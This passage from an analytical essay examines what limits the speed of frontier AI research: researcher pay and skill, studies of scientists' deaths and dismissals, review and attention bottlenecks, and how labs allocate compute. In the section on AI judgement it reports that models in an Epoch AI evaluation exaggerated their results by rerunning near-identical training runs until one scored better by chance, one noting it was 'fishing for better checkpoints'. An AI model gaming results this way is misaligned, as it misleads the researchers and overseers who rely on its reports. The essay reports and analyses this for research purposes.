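But a small contribution can justify a very large salary when the researcher works with expensive equipment. Meta planned $72 billion of capital spending for 2025. Someone who made that spending 0.1% more productive would add $72 million of value, more than Deitke's average annual pay, even though a 0.1% change in the pace of research would be too small to notice. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be a reasonable price for an AI superstar at a company that had made $62.4 billion in profit the year before. The compute view would therefore also predict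 high pay, because a lab that spends more on chips should pay more for people who waste fewer of them.

Companies may also be paying for knowledge of how rivals train their models. The Chinese article calls this the "recipe", which includes the size of the model, the mix of data and the many small tricks that a team learns from failed runs. One headhunter thought only about 200 people in China could lead a large initial training run. A recipe is valuable because the previous employer has already been through the failures, but a company only needs to learn it once. Hiring for recipes helps followers catch up more than it moves the frontier. The search for recipes could explain why Meta wanted OpenAI's reasoning researchers. It explains Deitke's offer less well, since he came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes much of its work.

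A company might also hire someone to keep that person away from a competitor. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies base their bids on how much they would lose if a rival hired the researcher, so pay is highest for whichever skill is scarcest and falls when the shortage moves elsewhere. If so, an offer can exceed the value the researcher would add. The same commentary reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, which makes its spending look less effective. Those counts don't show whether the new hires were better than the people who left.

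Skill is also hard to separate from compute because good researchers want chips. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called having the most compute per researcher an advantage "for attracting the best people" as well as for the work itself. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from organisations with the most compute. It doubts that talent could make up for having a tenth as much. Those organisations may have been quicker because they had more chips to work with or because the chips had attracted the best people.

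According to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神"看不上"大厂* (万, 2026), Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with much less compute than the leading American labs, said that money and resources were not the problem and that the company's biggest risk was losing its team. A founder trying to keep staff has reason to say this whether or not it is true, but it is surprising from a company with so few chips. The same article relays an Axios report that low morale and departures contributed to a delay of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model. If that is correct, it is more direct evidence than any salary, because it links the loss of people to a model's delay.

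The offers are good evidence that companies expect to profit from exceptional researchers, but poor evidence of how much those researchers speed up a lab.

### When science lost people or buildings

The ideal way to measure what a researcher adds would be to remove researchers at random and see what happens to the work. Economists have found events in other sciences that come close to this.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. They tracked the scientists' co-authors before and after the death and compared them with co-authors of stars who were still alive. Ordinary departures are hard to interpret because people often leave when work is already going badly, a problem that sudden deaths mostly avoid. After a star died, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did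 not recover. The loss was greatest for people working on similar ideas, and physical distance made less difference. This suggests that the stars had contributed ideas rather than, say, access to a nearby laboratory.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Former collaborators published about 20% less in those fields afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the deceased published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. An eminent scientist can therefore help close colleagues while discouraging other approaches, perhaps without meaning to.

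Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the loss of people with the loss of equipment in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. Some departments lost much of their staff and others lost nobody. Allied bombing in the Second World War later destroyed some departments' buildings and left others intact. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing had much to do with how well a department's research was going, so Waldinger could estimate the effects of both.

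| Loss | Short-term fall in a department's output | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Output stayed lower for decades |
| 10% of its buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

(A standard deviation measures how much departments' output typically varied.) Losing people did four times as much damage at first, and the damage lasted. Losing stars did the most damage, largely because they had attracted other good scientists. Stars seem to have done less for the colleagues they already had. In another study of the dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that scientists became less productive when good colleagues in their own department had to leave.

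Respected leaders probably attract other researchers to AI labs too. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI research, left in August 2026 to found a company, three senior researchers went with him. A lab that loses a respected leader may therefore lose other researchers as well as that person's own work, and find it harder to hire replacements.

The fourfold ratio almost certainly doesn't carry over to AI labs. A mathematician in 1943 could work with paper and borrowed books, and even a chemistry department spent little on equipment by the standards of an AI lab. By the previous section's estimate, Anthropic spent more on research compute in 2025 than it could have spent on research staff. A lab that lost its data centre would have to stop running experiments. Universities could also repair their buildings after the war, but most of the dismissed scientists never returned. An AI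 lab today may be able to replace a researcher sooner than it can get a new data centre.

Resignations also differ from deaths, because an AI researcher who moves to a competitor brings it their skill and the old lab's recipe. That changes the gap between the two labs more than a death would, but the field as a whole may lose nothing. The 5% to 8% figure therefore can't be converted into months of delay at a lab. Still, close collaborators kept more than 90% of their output even after a star died, a smaller loss than the pay packages might suggest.

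### Can AI supply the judgement?

Skilled people would matter less to a lab's pace if AI models could choose experiments and interpret results as well as they do. Anthropic tested a small part of this on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems with Claude. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave various models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

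Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher had made a poor choice, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its staff. As a check, the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of those comparisons. If Mythos Preview also scored 20% on the strong moments, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were weak, which is presumably not the case.

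A model with worse judgement overall could still be useful as a second opinion, as long as someone can tell when to follow it. The judge in Anthropic's test had information about how the session ended that a researcher choosing between two suggestions would not have.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation that covered a whole research project. Two models had to invent a new method for post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

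On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% in a comparison that used equal running times and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. Even that improvement appeared to come from copying techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method made no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the example of the three teams, this would increase the number of useless ideas that reach a larger test. The lab would then either waste compute on them or need a person to check everything the agent reports.

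A shortage of original ideas can't be the whole explanation. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither fully matched its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several experiments had negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks, though they also say progress has been exceptionally fast.

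In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found that giving up too early was a major problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and GPUs for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

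The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, though nine of the study's eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

At least in these two projects, the agents were better at thinking of ideas than at knowing what would count as a fair test of them. Their initial ideas were fairly good, and both human reviewers noticed that they resembled what the original researchers had first tried. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and dropped them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its model budget.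 AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. The project's leaders are well known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon produce explosive progress. They acknowledge this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and say they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in much the same ways.

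All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and the rise from 51% to 64% on Anthropic's test took only five months. But the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless in November suggest that the weakness has lasted.

### How much originality a lab needs

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, thinks coding agents are making skill more important. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will become superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. Top researchers currently have to be able to implement ideas as well as come up with them, because large training systems are so complicated. Once agents can do the implementation, a lab can try almost any idea it can afford to run, and the main difference between labs will be the quality of their ideas. Lambert says this could make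 good ideas "much more valuable than good execution in software".

Anthropic had answered a similar objection in June. It accepts that people are still better at choosing problems and knowing when to give up, but it thinks most progress comes from incremental work, and Claude is very good at some of that. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small model. A skilled person can make it run four times as fast in four to eight hours, while Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times. The company argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before. It also suspects that taste is another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

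Lambert and Anthropic agree on a good deal. Lambert thinks it reasonable to predict that within two or three years AI will automate research on the initial training of current kinds of models, at least the choice of architecture and data. They disagree about what happens after the improvements that a computer can easily score have been made. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at frontier labs is open-ended, and nobody outside the labs seems to know either.

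Incremental work also needs judgement. The teams in the earlier example were only looking for 2% improvements, yet choosing better ideas doubled their progress. Prime Intellect, a company that tests agents on AI research, gave models a task where they improve a measured score by trial and error. None found a fundamentally new method, but they differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. Anthropic may therefore be right that labs rarely need a brilliant idea, but a person or an AI still has to decide which of many ordinary ideas to test. As long as people make most of these decisions, the pace also depends on how many they have time to make.

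## The case that researchers' attention is the binding limit

Researchers' attention is the time they have to direct work and judge results. It limits the number of decisions they can make, and is separate from the skill that makes those decisions good. Attention also differs from headcount, because only someone who knows a project can provide it. If a lab moves 50 engineers onto a project, none of them can tell on their first day whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug.

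People who think attention sets the pace argue that agents now produce far more work than researchers can judge. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its people. A research staff can't grow that quickly, so each person had much more machine work to direct and check.

A lab can't increase its researchers' attention quickly by hiring, because newcomers have to learn the project, mostly from people who are already short of time. Attention is also hard to divide, because whether one experiment deserves a follow-up often depends on what the others found. If two people each follow half of a project, neither knows enough to choose follow-ups unless they keep each other informed.

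### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing and gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part took a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster. A job that used to take 10 hours now takes 5.5, half an hour for coding and 5 hours for everything else, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take 5 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 2 times.

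Running many agents in parallel doesn't raise this limit. The researcher can work on another project while one agent codes, but each project still needs 5 hours of the researcher's own time. A 40-hour week therefore allows eight projects, compared with four before.

The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which is often wrong. Checking an agent's code can take longer than checking one's own. If it adds an hour and a half, the job takes 7 hours and the speedup falls to 1.4. Agents may also help with the other half of the job, for example by plotting results, which would raise the maximum speedup. People also take on projects that need more code once code is easy to produce, so the original shares of time become a poor guide to the speedup.

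Anthropic's figures roughly fit the law. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. If coding had become eight times faster, the formula would make research less than twice as fast as long as coding used to take less than 57% of the time, which is plausible. However, a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern, and eight times as much code doesn't mean that coding is eight times as fast. METR's *Notes* lists an argument by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, that under standard economic assumptions the extra code implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. That could be true even if the lab is less than twice as fast, because individuals' extra work may be waiting for review or compute.

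### How a review queue overloads

The software engineer Addy Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that code review used to keep up with code writing almost by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than anyone can read it.

A simple queue shows what happens next. The numbers are an illustration, not data from a lab. One reviewer can handle an average of 10 items a day and takes them in order. Items arrive at random times, some take much longer than others, and nobody submits less when the queue gets long. In the standard version of this model, the long-run average delay between an item's arrival and the reviewer's decision is:

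delay in days = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average delay | Average number of unfinished items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 8 increases the workload by 60% but adds less than a third of a day to the delay, while raising them from 8 to 9.5 increases the workload by only 19% and quadruples the delay. The reviewer can't save idle hours for busy days, and one who is busy 95% of the time has few idle hours to clear a backlog. A lab whose agents produce a little more each month may therefore not notice a problem until it is close to the limit.

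When a reviewer is close to capacity, a small improvement shortens delays a lot. If 9.5 items arrive each day, a reviewer who could handle 11 a day instead of 10 would cut the delay from two days to two thirds of a day.

Real queues don't grow forever, because people react to them. The programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people. Reviewers can also start skimming. An overloaded lab might therefore have no visible queue, because people don't submit some of their ideas and reviewers don't read every change properly.

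### Reports from the labs

Anthropic says human review became a new bottleneck as its staff pushed more code. O'Reilly quotes an Anthropic employee who calls review the main constraint. Anthropic reports a similar problem outside engineering, where staff working with capable models have come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. The company doesn't say whether it lacks the people or the chips.

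*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers at OpenAI, later seven, built a software product without writing any code themselves. In five months, OpenAI's Codex agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 merged changes. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. As the agents got faster, human testing of the product became the bottleneck, and Lopopolo calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource". The team responded by giving the agents access to the running application, its logs and its performance data, so that they could find and fix more faults themselves.

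In Lopopolo's account, throughput increased as the team grew from three engineers to seven, which suggests that attention can be easier to divide among people than advocates of this view think. The engineers had written down their decisions and made the software follow strict structural rules, which probably left newcomers less to learn from colleagues. But the team was building a new software product, and a research project with unexpected results is harder to write down in advance.

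OpenAI's figures for its research staff suggest that agents still need people during longer tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

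At Google, Boonstra's *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026) describes the same shift from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, extends the argument to science in general, where agents have made hypotheses easy to generate but testing them is still slow. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on the agent Co-Scientist, points out that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and that it may take an expert to notice.

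"Validation" in that article covers two different problems, though. In biology, cells need time to grow and scientists compete for laboratory space. More attention would not shorten these delays, just as it would not shorten a wait for chips. Mathematics fits the attention view better. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing system Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. AI research has both problems, since running an experiment takes compute and interpreting the results takes attention.

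Most of these statements are about code, and they come from companies that sell coding agents, but independent evidence also supports the review bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. As a result, only part of the gain in coding reached the firms' output. In a survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. That survey is weaker evidence because a company that sells AI code review sponsored it.

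In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per line of code fell by more than half, while the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Multiplying the two gives roughly as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time and spread it over more code. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall average. Comments could also have become rarer because the code needed fewer of them.

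### When agents do the research

Reviewing research usually takes more judgement than reviewing code. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, so they couldn't just throw the rest away.

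Most scientists are probably under less strain than that. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Among the respondents who said AI saved them time, checking its work used up over a quarter of the savings for 46%, and a quarter or less for the other 54%.

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, say human attention is the binding constraint on research done by agents. One person can start 100 agents in an afternoon but then has to make sense of 100 reports, many of which reach similar conclusions by similar methods. Exploratory work is the hardest to check because the reader has to judge the agents' methods as well as the result, including approaches they never tried, and one early mistake can undermine everything that depends on it. At worst, checking the work takes as much effort as doing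 it. Attention may limit research that makes models more capable less severely, since computers can score more of that work.

### METR's two simulated days

In March 2026, METR ran an exercise to find out what would limit its own work if agents were much better (Kwa, 2026). A manager and two researchers spent two hours pretending to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the real models of the time. Everything else stayed as it was in February 2026. The players followed their actual priorities and wrote down what they and their agents did in each simulated hour. Kwa acted as game master and decided how well the agents did on tasks that had no clear measure of success. The group got through two simulated working days.

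Most participants guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with the real models. Kwa advises against putting much weight on these guesses, because participants may have been too optimistic about what they would finish. If the true speedup were threefold, a 17-fold increase in time horizon would have raised the speed of work by about 30% for each doubling of the horizon.

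The players had trouble setting priorities and staying organised. The agents carried out ideas almost as quickly as people could type them, so there was little reason to try only the best idea, but running the top three at once gave the players more to keep track of. They spent their time understanding the results when a task was easy for the agents, and checking the work when it was near the limit of the agents' abilities. By the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding what two colleagues' agents had built.

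Agents could do perhaps 200 hours' worth of human work overnight, but only on tasks with a well-defined goal. Someone had to arrange each project so that such a task was ready by the evening.

Kwa also sketched a future METR project that would take 42 days, with agents working for only about 8 hours. Much of the remaining time has little to do with researchers' attention, including 10 days of waiting for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for an AI company to review the findings. Designing the study, repairing tasks, reading results and writing would take about 9 days. METR's leaders would take another 10 to approve the project and comment on drafts, presumably because they are busy with other work, as in the review queue.

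Tom Cunningham, who took part, thought agents could reduce that last delay by predicting what each leader would say about a draft. The researcher could then fix the obvious problems first and ask for comments only once. Cunningham compared the new job to running a university laboratory, where the head often has no time to follow detailed arguments, so students have little incentive to check them. Agents might avoid this problem because other agents can easily check their work. Cunningham also expected junior staff to struggle to contribute, which would make it even harder to increase the attention available by hiring.

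METR's game, with three players and imaginary agents, can show what kind of problem might arise but not how large it would be. METR tests models rather than training frontier ones, so it needs less compute than a lab. A lab playing the same game might have run out of chips before it ran out of researchers' attention.

### Letting AI do the reviewing

Agents may also be able to check the work they write. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer, which reads proposed code changes, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Lopopolo's team passed almost all of its reviewing to agents. More than one in five reviews on the code-hosting site GitHub now involves an agent, according to Osmani, who also uses agents to sort incoming changes before reading them.

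Automated checks still miss things that people care about. METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers rejected both of the agents' poor papers, but that doesn't show that they would recognise a good one. Ronacher also argues that if a machine has already reviewed its own code as critically as it can, people see only the changes that passed. They may then have fewer changes to check, but each could be harder to review.

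A lab could settle whether attention is the limit by measuring how many hours of human judgement go into each result it accepts. If it doubled its automated review and those hours barely fell, with finished work still waiting for the same few people, attention would still be the limit. If the hours fell sharply and the lab later found no more mistakes than before, the attention view would be wrong, at least for that kind of work.

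### Accepting less checking

Managers can also shorten the queue by requiring fewer reviews. Lopopolo's team doesn't require human review of changes and lets very little block a merge. Lopopolo argues that this would be irresponsible for a team with low output, but that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Some researchers also read less code now. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

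So how much attention limits research depends on how carefully people check the work. But checking less carefully can postpone work rather than save it. Lopopolo's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code from their agents, until they automated much of that too. In research, a mistake can also waste compute. In the earlier example of the three teams, reading the results of small tests less carefully raised the compute needed for each improvement by about 70%.

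People who are short of time may also check the wrong things. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) treats academic peer review as a way of rationing scarce attention. It draws on an economic theory that people with many tasks shift their effort to the ones they are judged on. A lab that judges researchers by the number of experiments they run or the amount of code they merge could therefore end up with less checking where it matters most.

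If researchers' attention is still the limit after a lab relaxes its checks, merged work will increase much faster than results that hold up. The lab will reverse more changes, see more promising ideas fail in larger tests and spend more time working out why. If useful results increase as fast as merged work, the old checks were mostly unnecessary.

Bodkin and colleagues want to stop labs from relaxing their checks too far. They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. At least one team member would have to be able to answer any question about the design, the code and how the team did the work. After a serious failure, the lab would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it. Under this rule, human attention would limit the pace of research by design, however good AI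 agents became.

### If compute runs out first

OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic thinks that if AI systems could do all the research themselves, the pace would depend only on compute and how efficiently they used it. Researchers' attention could then be a temporary limit, lasting from when people stopped writing the code until agents make the decisions.

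An event at OpenAI in August 2026 supports the view that compute is the limit. Security restrictions on the company's Astra model cut the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on models of that class by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. But OpenAI doesn't say whether those experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced, or whether anyone had time to study the results. Agents can easily fill a cluster with mediocre experiments, so high chip use doesn't prove that chips are the limit.

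A lab could test whether attention is the limit by comparing how long approved experiments wait for chips with how long finished ones wait for someone to act on them. If attention is the limit, the wait after experiments finish should be longer, and extra chips should mostly produce more unread results. This comparison could mislead, because researchers who are too busy to reject weak experiments will also create a queue for chips. The lab could avoid that problem by running a trial in which it gives some teams more compute, frees researchers on other teams from unrelated duties, and counts how many of each group's findings hold up in a larger test.

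Whether researchers' attention is the binding limit probably depends on the size of the experiments. A cluster might finish hundreds of small ones in a day, producing more results than a team could read carefully. A single large run can occupy the same chips for weeks, which leaves researchers plenty of time to think about the last result.

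## How a lab's organisation speeds or slows its research

Every lab has to divide its chips and researchers among projects. People who think organisation sets the pace argue that two labs with similar resources can progress at very different rates because one divides those resources better. Labs differ in how many people they put on a problem, who can start or stop a project, and who gets the compute.

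The usual example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Google's researchers had invented the Transformer three years earlier, and Google had plenty of chips. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and later co-led the research group Google Brain. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he remembers waking up stressed every day while OpenAI scaled up the model, because Google seemed likely to build such a model first. He blames Google's organisation for its failure.

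### The penalty for working in parallel

Organisation would matter less if research grew in proportion to staff. Economists usually assume that it grows more slowly:

research per month = c · N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and λ is the exponent on labour from the Jones model described earlier. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the output, because 4^0.5 = 2.

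| λ | Output with 4 times the staff | Output with 100 times the staff | Staff needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 40 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 32 times |

This penalty applies even if every new researcher arrives with a full share of compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in a factory can at least make twice as many goods, but a lab that doubles everything might discover the same algorithm twice, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing.

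Duplication can waste a lot of effort even when there are many ideas to choose from. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, without telling anyone, they test 63 different ideas on average. With 400 researchers the average is 98, so four times the staff tests only about 1.5 times as many ideas.

Researchers can avoid duplicating work by talking to each other, but that takes time, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 780 among 40. Large labs therefore split into teams that mostly don't follow each other's work, so they end up duplicating some of it. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen, who spent about a year at the company, remembers three or four prototypes of the coding agent Codex and about half a dozen software libraries for jobs such as managing queues.

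Some steps also have to be done in order. If a project needs four experiments that take a week each, and each depends on the result of the last, it takes four weeks whether the team has five people or fifty.

Nobody has published a measurement of λ for a frontier lab. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates for research in general and got an average of about 0.2, a severe penalty. They found some publication bias, and studies that measured research effort by labour tended to give higher estimates. A λ of 0.2 can't plausibly hold for labs of every size, because it would mean that 1,000 researchers achieve only as much as one researcher working four times as fast. It is more plausible for a lab that already has thousands of staff, where it would mean that adding 10% more increases output by only 2%.

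If λ is constant, then however low it is, a lab with enough AI researchers could progress at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In his model, useful research effort is limited either by the researchers and their equipment or by the lab's ability to divide up, coordinate and recombine their work, whichever is scarcer. He calls this ability "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. If it improves as fast as the supply of AI research effort, the usual argument for an intelligence explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or growth speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating indefinitely.

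Copies of an AI model should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code, logs and context without years of training. But they also share biases, which could slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how much of this work can happen in parallel. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. *AIRA_2* (2026) had already fitted a formula for how the performance of AI research agents depends on their number and running time. The formula matched the results closely and showed diminishing returns to both. But it assumes that enough agents would approach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short, which is the kind of assumption Trammell rejects. A close match over the range tested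 can't show how a million agents would perform.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to Trammell's experiment, though with only four agents. Running in parallel, they beat a single agent on three of four tasks, including a programming-contest problem, where they did 21% better. On the fourth, research on training a small language model, they did no better than one agent, which is discouraging because this task was the most like a lab's own work.

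Some of the penalty may come from how people run the agents. On most of the tasks, progress slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, and communication between the agents didn't prevent this. On one problem where the parallel agents kept improving, a team whose agents periodically discarded their sessions and started new ones finished 15% ahead of them. If results like this hold up, a lab could get more from the same agents by managing them differently.

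The best team size may also shrink as agents improve, according to the theoretical model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026). Each person can already get a lot done with agents, so adding another person eventually creates more coordination work than output.

### A few large bets or many small projects

A lab's leaders can give most of the compute to a few large projects or let researchers spread it over many small ones. According to Luan, Google Brain spread it through a market in which researchers used credits to buy chips at prices that depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to do a giant training run had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. OpenAI instead chose a small number of big scientific results to aim for and moved people and chips towards them. Luan thinks Google would have won if it had given half of its AI chips to Noam Shazeer, who was already talking about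 trillion-parameter models in 2017.

In the earlier example, the first research team ran 100 small experiments and made training about 10% more efficient, so half as much compute would allow 50 experiments and a gain of about 5%. Suppose the lab could instead use that half on one large run, which would make training 50% more efficient if it worked and achieve nothing if it failed. On average, the large run is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 10%. But if 20 researchers each control a twentieth of the compute, none of them can start the large run without persuading nine others to contribute theirs.

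Central control is most useful for methods that only work at scale, since small projects will never reveal them. It also makes mistakes larger. OpenAI's big early project on the video game Dota 2 relied on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Luan now calls starting from scratch with that method "a pretty terrible way to get there quickly", where "there" means capable general agents. GPT-3 is also a flattering example because it succeeded, and few people ask the leaders of large failed projects how they allocated compute.

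By 2024, OpenAI's research was far less centralised than Luan's account might suggest. When French-Owen joined that May and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one, though the company later made one. Researchers often started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around the promising ones. Once the company had chosen a direction, it moved people quickly. A team of about 17 took Codex from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks, and when it needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two were ready the next day. Codex was a product launch, however, and moving people quickly might not help as much on a research project with no clear finish.

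French-Owen also describes drawbacks. Researchers tended to leave a problem alone if it seemed boring or already solved. Good research managers, who could connect separate efforts and combine them in a bigger training run, were very valuable and in short supply.

Giving researchers this much freedom produces many projects. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes how Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute, in a lab with 500 people and about 300 projects to rank. If each person worked on only one project, the average project would have fewer than two people.

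DeepSeek reportedly also combined the two approaches. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that any researcher could use the training cluster without approval and recruit interested colleagues, and that the company gave an idea more resources once it showed potential. His example was multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. It began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent several months making it work. This is a founder's description of his own company, and DeepSeek was small enough that open access to the cluster may have caused fewer conflicts than it would at OpenAI.

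If these accounts are right, both companies let people start small projects freely and concentrated resources later. Brain's market let people start projects but made it very hard to concentrate resources. The difficult part is deciding when to do so. OpenAI's spare Codex prototypes took some engineers' time, but if managers had picked one in the first week, they might have picked the wrong one. Duplicate full training runs would be much harder to justify.

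### Small teams and freedom to fail

Studies of other sciences offer larger samples than a handful of AI labs. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used citations to estimate whether a piece of work had displaced what came before it:

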